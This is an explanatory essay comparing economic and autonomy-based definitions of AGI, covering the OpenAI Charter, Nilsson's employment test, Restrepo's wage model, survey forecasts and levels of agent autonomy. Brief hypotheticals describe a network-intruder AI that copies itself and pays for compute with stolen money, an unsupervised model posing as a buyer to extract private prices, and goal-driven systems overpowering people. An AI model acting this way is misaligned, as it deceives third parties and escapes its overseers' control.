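# Economic and Autonomy-Based Definitions of AGI, and Why They Can Come Apart

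## What are the two kinds of definition, and where did they come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, as opposed to a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. There is no agreed definition more precise than that. Under economic definitions, a system counts as AGI when it can do most or all of the work that people do for pay, usually at least as well and as cheaply. Under autonomy-based definitions, a system counts only if it pursues goals across many situations with little or no human direction. These are separate conditions, though people often treat them as one idea, probably because the robot colleague of science fiction satisfies both. A company or government that ties a promise or a rule to "AGI" commits itself to different things depending on which condition it has in mind.

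### The Charter definition and its shorter versions

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, combines both conditions by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that this wording has not changed since at least March 2019, although OpenAI's contract with Microsoft later needed a more concrete definition.

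The economic condition, "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is ambiguous in several ways. OpenAI did not specify whether "humans" means the typical worker in each job or the best one, whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether manual work counts. The definition also uses the plural "systems", so read literally, it allows a collection of specialised programs to count as AGI together, even if no single program is general. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had already called such a collection "Kludge AI" and said it would not have general intelligence, because it might not be able to apply what it learned in one domain to another.

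"Highly autonomous" is the autonomy condition, and OpenAI explained it even less. It didn't specify how long the system must work without supervision or which decisions it must make itself. On a weak reading, the system carries a task from instruction to result without a person steering each step. This adds little to the definition, because human help costs money and a system that beats human workers at most jobs nearly has to work this way. The strong reading adds a real requirement, because the system must also work out what to do next, over long periods and in situations that nobody briefed it on.

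The difference mattered from the start because OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Suppose such a project were two years from building software that does most paid work under close human direction. The promise would apply under the economic condition alone, but not under a strong reading of the full definition.

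OpenAI's leaders soon shortened the phrase. When the company announced OpenAI LP, a new legal structure for raising capital, co-founders Brockman and Sutskever defined AGI in *The OpenAI Mission* as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Automated" means only that a machine does the job, as a dishwasher does. But Brockman and Sutskever still had autonomy in mind, because they asked the reader to imagine a computer working "with minimal human input" and listed among the risks an AGI that pursues goals its operator has misspecified. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* later defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission without defining AGI.

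The same thing has happened outside the company. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes the Charter in its briefing *AGI* but then defines the term as AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work" to the standard of an expert, even when a complex project lasts for months. This definition leaves out manual work and the word "autonomous", though a project of several months leaves a good deal of room for judgement. When discussing severe risks, METR credits AGI with an "expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals", which might be a malicious user's goals or the system's own. That ability is not part of the definition, and METR offers no argument that it follows from being able to do expert work. It may well follow, but someone has to show it, and much of the disagreement between economic and autonomy-based definitions is about this step.

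### From Gubrud to the employment test

The economic line of definition is older than the Charter and began in a conference paper on future arms races. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used "artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud did not require them to be conscious, to resemble a brain, or to have any competence beyond what their application calls for. He cared about whether they could replace human brains in tasks, from running a mine to planning a battle.

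These are systems that people use, and Gubrud feared how they would use them in war. He argued that people limit the pace of arms production because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. Replacing them with computers, he thought, would create a war machine that "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance". In the same paper, he reported the argument that machines would inevitably escape human control, but he was more afraid that rival states might turn such technology against one another. So the catastrophe he described alongside the first known definition of AGI comes from machines that obey, and does not depend on their having goals of their own.

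Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave the economic definition a test. His *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) argued that people underrated AI if they expected it to create as much work as earlier technologies had. In 2005 he proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the passage. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress toward passing. His examples, taken from the listings of America's Job Bank, included computer programmer, paralegal and financial examiner, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected colleagues to object that this was far too hard, and replied by asking what they thought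 human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

According to MIRI, Nilsson first required that programs perform the jobs, but later in the same article decided it was enough to test whether they could. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. His change separated feasibility (whether AI could do the work if firms used it) from adoption (whether firms do use it), and later economic definitions have mostly kept it. MIRI suggested making the test concrete with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. It also noted that this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. A machine that passed them all would be well past "human-level" in the sense of matching any one human.

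The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's claim that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Few people would dispute this. But a definition based on automation also requires the converse, that a machine able to do most paid tasks would be human-level AI, which is much less obvious. Such a machine might lack something else that people had in mind, such as the capacity to act on its own.

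An economic definition may retain little of the autonomy condition. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, Katja Grace and her collaborators defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", wording that the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Artificial intelligence* preserves. "Unaided" rules out human help with the task, but the definition doesn't specify who chooses the task.

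### From software agents to goals

The term AGI came into general use without any reference to jobs. In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalled in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he thought the phrase lacked pizazz, but it was the best suggestion, and he began using it widely. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper only some years later.

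Gubrud and Goertzel both arrived at the term "artificial general intelligence", but they meant rather different things by it. For Gubrud, the point was that people could use the system. Goertzel wrote that the word "artificial" fits badly because AGI "isn't just about building systems to be our tools".

Goertzel's picture has roots in research on software agents, programs that act in some environment instead of only computing an answer. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set out the vocabulary in the 1990s. *Intelligent agents* (1995) defines autonomy as operating without direct human intervention and having some control over one's own actions and internal state. It treats goal-directed behaviour separately, as part of "pro-activeness", which means taking the initiative as well as responding to events. The distinction is useful because a system such as a thermostat can run for years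 without intervention and still have almost no initiative. In a later text, Jennings and Wooldridge describe an agent as acting autonomously "in order to meet its design objectives", so the objectives come from the designers. They also concede that autonomy is hard to define precisely.

Legg, who had named the field, also helped give it a definition of intelligence centered on goals. He and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts and looked for common features. Most described an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at something there, and adapts to conditions that nobody could have fully anticipated. Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized these features in one sentence in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a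 formula. They deliberately didn't list skills such as reasoning or planning, because they regarded intelligence as the effect of whichever skills an agent has.

Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but rejected the idea because it would limit each agent to a single goal. They also could not tell the agent what to do, since it might not understand language. Instead, they used a reward signal, a number that reaches the agent from outside and indicates how well it is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes its guess. The agent always seeks reward, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes, but in practice it pursues whatever the environment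 rewards.

So a goal-based definition is not necessarily an autonomy-based one. Legg and Hutter's agent must find its own way to the goal in unfamiliar conditions, but it need not choose the goal, and a person could in principle set every reward. Their definition still differs greatly from Gubrud's, because it measures the pursuit of goals, which he could leave out. Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent might be intelligent in the abstract without any objective, but added that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

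MIRI's *What is AGI?* combined the two kinds of definition before OpenAI existed. It explains general intelligence through goals, quoting Goertzel's phrase about "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources", but to recognise such a system in practice it leans towards Nilsson's employment test. That test works only if nothing can do the jobs without general intelligence, and the essay gives reasons to doubt this. Researchers once took chess as a sign of general intelligence, until machines won at it and remained narrow. MIRI suggests that an AI scientist of the 1960s might have thought the same of a car that drives itself through traffic, but Google built one using what the essay calls "cheats", such as mapping the roads in fine detail beforehand. Paid work may turn out to be a better indicator than chess or driving, but there may also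 be cheats for most of it.

There are other kinds of definition too. Psychometric definitions compare a system's scores on a range of cognitive abilities with those of a well-educated adult, and learning-efficiency definitions are based on how quickly a system learns new skills from limited experience. IBM, following a survey by Google DeepMind researchers, also lists definitions based on the Turing test, consciousness and analogies to the human brain.

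### Four concepts and a grid

Four terms are central to comparing the definitions, and insurance claims can illustrate each of them. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, such as reaching the right decision from a claim and the policy. Autonomy is how far it acts without human instruction, approval or correction. If a claims adjuster must approve each payment, autonomy is low, but the insurer can raise it by dropping that requirement, without changing the software. Goal-directedness is how far the system organises its behaviour around achieving an outcome and adapts to obstacles. If a hospital does not send its records, a strongly goal-directed system tries another department, then the patient, then a different kind of evidence, until it can close the claim. Substitution is the replacement of human labour with AI at a quality and cost that the buyer accepts. It has happened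 when the insurer no longer needs adjusters for the work.

Any of these can be high while another is low. A chess program is highly goal-directed, since it chooses every move to win, but it has little autonomy, since it does nothing until someone starts a game. A system "pursues goals autonomously" if it is both highly goal-directed and highly autonomous. There are four possibilities, depending on whether a system pursues goals autonomously and whether it can substitute for human labour, and an imagined system illustrates each.

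| | Pursues goals autonomously | Does not pursue goals autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| **Replaces most human labour** | The founder. Someone asks it once to build a profitable freight company. It hires, negotiates, rewrites its plan when a port closes, and carries on for years without anyone's approval. It could do the same in almost any trade. | The bureau. It covers almost every occupation, with robots for the manual ones. A customer orders one bounded piece of work, such as a tax return or a night's cleaning. It delivers the work and stops, and people decide what to order next. |
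| **Does not replace most human labour** | The intruder. It is expert at breaking into computer networks and useless as a bookkeeper or a nurse. It copies itself to new machines, pays for computing time with stolen money, and looks for another way in when a defender shuts it out. | The translator. It turns a document from one language into another on request. |

An economic definition counts both the founder and the bureau as AGI. The Charter definition clearly counts the founder, but it counts the bureau only if "highly autonomous" is meant in the weak sense, since the bureau finishes each order without step-by-step help. An autonomy-based definition excludes the bureau. The intruder is harder to classify under that definition because it is autonomous, but many people would think it too narrow to be called "general".

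Both dimensions are matters of degree, and real systems will fall somewhere between the cells. Being able to describe the bureau also doesn't prove that anyone could build it. If months of skilled work always require a system to organise itself around an outcome, every attempt to build a bureau would produce something closer to the founder.

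## What must an AI system do to count as a substitute for human workers?

An AI system substitutes for a worker when it does the same work at a quality and cost the buyer accepts. This is fairly easy to check for a single task. For example, an evaluator can give a clerk and a program the same invoices, then compare the results and what each charged. It is much harder to check for a whole economy. OpenAI's Charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which can be read in several ways, so people who agree about everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it meets the definition.

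Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance and failed under definitions based on psychometric scores or on learning new skills. The result was undecided under economic definitions, because good performance on tasks is not yet evidence that AI can replace labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are tentative. But the reasoning about economic definitions seems right, and it applies to newer systems too.

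### Nine tasks out of ten

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In a hypothetical economy, every job consists of ten tasks that take equal time and earn equal pay, and AI learns to do nine of them unaided and at negligible cost. The tenth task varies from job to job. For example, a surveyor still has to walk the site, and a lawyer still has to appear in court.

AI now does 90% of the tasks but cannot take over a single job, because every job has a part that only a person can do. Each worker used to spend a tenth of the day on that part. Now they can spend the whole day on it, and so produce up to ten times as much. Whether AI does "most work" in this economy depends on how we count:

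| What we count | Share that AI can do | Is that "most work"? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in today's jobs | 90% | Yes |
| Today's wages, divided among the tasks | 90% | Yes |
| Whole jobs | 0% | No |
| Tasks that people still do for pay afterwards | 0% | No |

The number of people out of work also doesn't measure whether AI can substitute for human workers, because it depends on customer demand as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI lets one worker produce as much as ten did before, but cannot do any occupation from start to finish. Nine in ten workers lose their positions if customers buy only as much as before, but everyone stays employed if lower prices lead customers to buy ten times as much.

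How much human labor an AI system saves depends on how much supervision it needs. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a person an hour, and AI does nine of them. If a person has to check those nine, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing them, the job still needs 1.9 hours of human work and output per worker rises about fivefold. If checking takes half as long, the job needs 5.5 hours and output per worker less than doubles.

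Survey researchers sometimes use the task reading. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked people how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. In the imagined economy, 80% would mean that a person still does two tasks in every job and that output rises at most fivefold, so a respondent could expect this and also expect to stay employed without contradiction. But in both groups, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

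### Ability, use and price

Economic definitions also differ on whether AI must be doing the work or, as Nilsson came to think, need only be able to do it. A good reason for his view is that if AGI depends on adoption, a licensing rule or a strike can postpone it without any change in the technology. Slow-moving industries can postpone it too, because firms need time to reorganise around a new tool, and some never do.

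Feasibility is harder to observe than actual replacement. Wages and payrolls are mostly public facts, while the claim that a system could do the work if firms used it is about something that hasn't happened. Benchmarks of paid tasks partly address this problem, but they cover tasks that someone has already separated from the rest of the job and specified in writing. OpenAI and Microsoft at one point avoided the problem by agreeing on a profit figure of $100 billion, which accountants can verify.

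To substitute for human workers, an AI system must also do the work at a competitive cost. If a system needed $10,000 worth of computing to do an hour of legal work, it would have the ability, but no client would accept it as a substitute. The Charter definition doesn't mention cost, while the definition of high-level machine intelligence that Katja Grace and her collaborators use requires machines to work "more cheaply" than people. If cost is included, whether a system counts as a substitute depends on local wages. AI that does an hour of bookkeeping for $8 could replace bookkeepers in a country where they earn $30 an hour, but not in one where they earn $3.

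It is also unclear how well the system must perform. Aguilera Briones notes that a standard such as "better than the average human" at cognitive tasks doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. An average score also doesn't show how serious a system's errors are, which matters in paid work. A system might beat the typical worker in 95 cases out of 100 but make mistakes in the other five that no trained person would make. An advertising firm would probably accept that system, while an air traffic control centre would not.

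If people must check AI's work because it is unreliable, AI has replaced only part of the labour. When Sacher and colleagues asked how much time AI saves, 26% of US adults who use it in their jobs said that it cuts the time for a task by at least three quarters, as did 59% of Anthropic staff. But these people are still doing the tasks, with AI's help, so a definition that requires AI to work unaided, such as the one from Grace's surveys, would not count them as replaced.

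### Which work counts

Whether AI can do "most" work also depends on how work is measured. Suppose a town has 60 cleaners, carers and builders who each earn $30,000 a year, and 40 office workers who each earn $90,000. An AI that can do all of the office work and none of the rest can do 40% of the jobs, but two-thirds of the work measured by wages. If we follow METR and count only non-physical work, it can do nearly all of it. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests measuring by wages, but that counts an hour of a banker's time for more than an hour of a nurse's and leaves out unpaid work such as raising one's own children.

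Nilsson deliberately included manual jobs, such as dishwasher and roofer's helper. Excluding manual work makes AGI easier to reach and to test, since no robot is needed. But it also makes the definition a weaker guide to the effects on employment, because people who lose office jobs could still move into manual ones.

The list of paid jobs also changes over time. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that the economic definition fails for this reason. Once machines outperform people at some kind of work, he says, that work loses its value, and people mostly stop doing it and find other paid work. A thousand years ago, no one could have imagined that few people would farm and many would be management consultants or rheumatologists. He thinks it is preposterous to claim that a technology would outperform people at the work they invented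 in response to it.

Togelius also imagines taking a large language model into the distant past, with a computer and a big battery. It could give advice on sowing or boat-building, but it could not milk a cow or bring in the wheat. Since that economy could support only a few advisers, a system that can do much of today's paid work would have been of little use then. He concludes that the economic definition is relative to a time and culture, and that AGI is a useless and even misleading concept.

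An economic definition of AGI needs to specify the date of the work it covers. If it uses a fixed list, such as the paid work of 1700, then tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines can together do most of that work and would count as generally intelligent, which no one would want. Suppose the list instead changes to include whatever people do for pay after the economy has adjusted to the new technology. Tractors then fail the test, as they should, but a system that can do every job of 2026 might also fail, if people have since moved on to work it can't do. We would also have to wait years for the economy to adjust before we could apply the test.

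His stronger claim, that people will always find paid work that machines can't do better, relies on the history of machines that each did a narrow range of things. Farmhands displaced by tractors could take factory jobs because a tractor couldn't learn to do them. A system that learned new work as quickly and cheaply as people do could take the new jobs too. People disagree about whether anyone can build such a system, and the history of tractors isn't much evidence either way. So the objection is strong against definitions that use a list of jobs, but much weaker against a definition that requires AI to do any work people might turn to.

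### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, adopts a definition of that demanding kind and works out what would follow for wages and growth. He starts from a list of every kind of productive work. For each kind, written ω, a number α(ω) gives the amount of compute (computing resources) needed to do what one person does in a unit of time, say an hour. If no program can do the work, α(ω) is infinite. The total amount of work ω that gets done is

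X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L(ω) is the human labour assigned to it and Q(ω) is the compute. The two terms are added together, so compute can stand in for people within each kind of work, at a fixed rate of exchange.

In Restrepo's sense, the economy has AGI once α(ω), the compute needed to do work ω, is finite for all work, not just most of it. This definition requires only that it be feasible to turn compute into each kind of work. Whether anyone does so depends on the price.

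In general, a firm automates a task when the compute for it costs less than the wage. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes 50 units of compute, an hour of therapy takes 500, and a unit costs 40 cents. The compute then costs $20 for an hour of bookkeeping and $200 for an hour of therapy. If bookkeepers earn $30 an hour and therapists $60, firms will automate the bookkeeping and leave the therapy to people, even though AGI exists and could do both. The relevant price of compute is its opportunity cost, which is the value of what the same compute could have produced in its best alternative use.

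Restrepo makes two assumptions that other authors might not grant. He assumes that computers can control whatever machinery physical work requires, and he counts the energy they use as part of the compute. He also assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a "human touch". He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if a system matched the world's best, was available at any hour and never tired. This is persuasive for patients who mainly want to get better, but less so for customers who specifically want a person, as someone confessing to a priest might. For that kind of work α(ω) is arguably infinite, and if it is, AGI by this definition would never arrive, however capable the machines became.

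He then asks what happens as compute grows without limit while the supply of human labour stays fixed. The answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of work:

- *Bottleneck work* is work that the economy cannot keep growing without. If output is to rise indefinitely, either the amount of this work must rise indefinitely too, or the value of one more unit of it must. Restrepo's possible examples include energy production, logistics and science.
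- *Supplementary work* is work that can stay at a fixed amount while output rises indefinitely, without becoming ever more valuable. He suggests the arts, hospitality and judicial work, and perhaps academic economics.

In this model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. If only people did one bottleneck task, such as maintaining power lines, the fixed number of human hours spent on it would limit the whole economy as compute expanded everything else. Each extra hour would become more valuable, and once it was worth more than the compute needed to replace it, firms would automate the task. The value of human labor in supplementary work need not reach that point, so people may keep doing some of it permanently.

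Comparative advantage may not protect human workers here. Under this principle, two countries gain from trade when each does what it gives up least to do, even if one is better at everything. But Restrepo points out that complete specialisation doesn't work when only one partner keeps growing. That partner would produce ever more of its own goods and run short of the other's, so it ends up making both.

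### What happens to wages

Once compute is doing all the bottleneck work, it also determines what human work is worth. Return to the bookkeeper. An hour of bookkeeping by a person saves 50 units of compute, which can produce $20 worth of something else. No employer will pay more than $20, because compute would do the job for that amount. Employers won't get away with paying less, because a competitor could hire the bookkeeper and keep the difference. If workers with the same skill can do several kinds of work, they move to the one that saves the most compute. The wage for skill s therefore converges to

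W(s) = A × CEU(s)

where A is the value of what one unit of compute produces, and CEU(s), the "compute-equivalent units" of the skill, is the compute needed to replace a person in the most compute-intensive work that the skill allows.

That formula covers people whose best work is also work that AI does. The others, such as the therapists, earn less than the cost of replacing them, because firms would automate their work if their wages rose above that cost. So the formula sets a ceiling on everyone's wages. Output keeps growing with compute while wages stop at the ceiling, so labour's share of national income falls toward zero.

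Under Restrepo's assumptions, workers as a group do not become poorer in absolute terms. If their total wages fell below the old level, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they did before, and earn the old wages there. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone would need other scarce resources, such as land, because it would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. The argument also covers only total wages, so particular groups of workers can still lose a great deal.

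The delay between feasibility and adoption depends on what is scarce. If algorithms are scarce and compute is plentiful, firms automate each kind of work as soon as someone discovers how, so there is no delay. This case resembles the economy with ten tasks. While AI still can't do one task, workers can earn a premium for it, because everyone needs that work and only humans can do it. Once AI can do that task too, the premium disappears and their wage drops suddenly to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

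If compute is scarce, AGI may exist long before it replaces many people. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and about 10²¹ for all the economy's computers, a figure he takes from a 2023 source. If replacing one worker took as much compute as one brain, those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. The true requirement might be far lower, and the stock of computers has grown since 2023.

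The model has variables for human labour, skills, compute and the compute that each kind of work requires, and a function that turns work into output, but no variable for the AI's goals. Restrepo says that the systems need no human input or guidance to perform their tasks, which is autonomy in the weak sense of finishing a job without help. But the equations would be the same for the bureau, which delivers each order and stops, for the founder, which pursues a plan for years, and for a system that secretly wanted something else, because the model allocates compute to work whatever the system's goals are. An economist can therefore define AGI, and derive its effects on wages and growth, without taking a position on whether AI needs goals to do all valuable work, a question the model leaves open.

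### How the wording changes forecasts

Experts give very different dates for when AI will replace human labour depending on whether they are asked about tasks or jobs. Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks some participants when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and her collaborators define by tasks. It asks others when there will be "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people.

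The combined forecasts reach a 50% chance by the years below. The figures for the two earlier surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Those for the latest survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
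| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This order is backwards, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can surely do every occupation. Full automation of labour, read literally, should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. But the same pattern has appeared in repeated surveys with hundreds or thousands of respondents, so chance is not a good explanation.

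The wording matters less at lower probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts reached a 10% chance in 2027 for every task and in 2037 for every occupation, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at a 50% chance.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests in passing that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which would explain a delay. But AI Impacts asked about feasibility. The definition says that machines "could be built", and *Thousands of AI Authors* describes occupations as "automatable". Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, in which case they answered a different question.

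According to Portfolio's account of the survey, it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and framing may explain part of it. Another possibility is that "task" suggests something bounded, like summarising a report, while "occupation" suggests a nurse's whole shift, including the parts that no one would think to list. Researchers who picture tasks might notice that AI can do most of the work, while those who picture occupations notice what is left. This is only a guess, but if it's right, the later dates come from people who were thinking more concretely about what replacing a worker involves.

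These years are rough estimates. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, so they predate every model of 2025 and 2026. About 10% of the researchers it contacted replied, and AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. Newer answers might well make both dates earlier. But asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by 56 years, far more than the five years by which the date for "every task" moved between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

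## What does it mean for an AI system to pursue goals autonomously?

Restrepo could leave goals out of his model because he only needed to know how much compute each kind of work takes. An autonomy-based definition also depends on how a system behaves while it works, and people use "autonomous" for at least four different things:

- *Unsupervised operation*: the system works without human instruction, approval or correction.
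- *Goal-directedness*: the system organises its behaviour around an outcome and adapts when something gets in the way.
- *Choice of goals*: the system decides what to aim at, instead of receiving the aim from a person.
- *Self-sufficiency*: the system could carry on if people stopped providing electricity, hardware and repairs.

These properties don't always occur together. A satnav finds a new route when a road closes, but the driver chooses the destination. A teenager chooses their own goals but depends on their parents for food. A dandelion survives without help but, as far as we know, doesn't choose anything. "Highly autonomous" in OpenAI's Charter could refer to any of the first three properties, but probably not to self-sufficiency.

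### One model, three uses

Suppose a consultancy sells a yearly report on the market for used electric buses for $5,000, and always uses the same AI model to write it. In the first year, an analyst collects the sales records and asks the model for a report. The model replies within minutes and does nothing more. In the second year, the model has a web browser, an email account and a small budget. It proposes each step, such as buying a dataset or writing to a bus company, and the analyst approves or refuses. In the third year, the analyst gives the model the same tools and doesn't look at its work for a week.

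The client gets an equally good report each year at the same price, so someone who judged only the product would see no difference. The consultancy would notice that the analyst spends fewer hours on it, but those hours are a poor guide to the risk. The worst outcome in the first year is a bad report, while in the third year the model could pose as a buyer to obtain a company's private prices, and the analyst might not find out for a week, if at all.

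Only the amount of supervision clearly changes from year to year. The analyst sets the goal every time, and the model always depends on computers that people maintain. Goal-directedness is harder to judge. If the model tends to look for another source when a bus company refuses to answer, it may have had that tendency in the first year too, when nothing could reveal it. An evaluator who only sees a model answer questions may therefore learn little about how it would behave when working unsupervised for a week.

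### Levels of supervision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. To show that the level doesn't depend on the technology, they keep the model, tools and request the same at every level. In each case, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

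| Level | User's role | What happens | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports. | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and work in parallel. | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks the user for advice and preferences. | The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over. |
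| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data, and contacts the user only about obstacles such as a missing password, or for a sign-off. | The user approves or rejects. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report and works around obstacles by itself. | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off. |

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, which need not rise with its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that does simple calculations all day unsupervised is highly autonomous.

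The "user" in this scheme can be another AI, so an agent that asks a second AI to approve each step has a low level of autonomy even if no person takes part. A company of AI managers and AI workers could therefore consist mostly of low-autonomy agents and still run without any human supervision. To find out whether people are in control, we would have to look at the whole company instead of rating each agent.

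To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest first running it on a set of tasks without a user. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, evaluators repeat the tasks with increasing help until it succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level. The procedure is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish between two reasons an agent may need a person. The developer may have required it to ask for approval, or it may not be good enough to finish alone. The distinction matters for safety because a developer can quickly remove an approval step.

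*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, also separates autonomy from ability. It grades systems by performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo reaches the Virtuoso level, but only in a narrow domain. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the "Emerging" level, below Competent.

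Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from AGI level, on a scale that runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. The consultancy's model would therefore be at the same AGI level in all three years. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes the underlying principle to them, that what matters most is an AGI's capabilities, not how it does its tasks. Morris and colleagues still care about autonomy because they associate its levels with new risks and with changes in how people interact with AI.

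The two scales are not fully independent, though. If the tasks include running a business for a year, a system that needs help every hour will also score badly on performance. So how much autonomy AGI requires under this scheme depends partly on how long the tasks are.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing, and they propose five levels of it instead. These levels would help classify systems like the imagined intruder, which is an expert at breaking into networks. It does more than a Go program but still seems too narrow to be called "general".

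### Competence at reaching goals

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence concerns goal-directedness. Their formula adds up how well an agent does in every possible environment, and gives simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
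- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive.
- E is the set of environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
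- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 bits and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that collects 0.8 of the reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one would score 0.1, while a specialist that collects all the reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one would score about 0.001. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, since that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

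An agent also scores higher under the formula if it plans ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It can rest for a small reward or climb for none, and after climbing it always slides down for a larger reward. The rewards halve with each turn, but climbing and sliding still earns over five times as much as resting for two turns, so an agent that considers only the next reward does worse because it stays at the bottom.

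Everitt, Lea and Hutter argue in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that the ability to achieve goals across environments is the kind of intelligence that matters for control. If two agents in the same environment have conflicting goals, and one is much better at achieving goals across environments, that agent will typically get its way. The same argument applies to an AI system and people, if the system is much better at this than they are and its goals differ from theirs.

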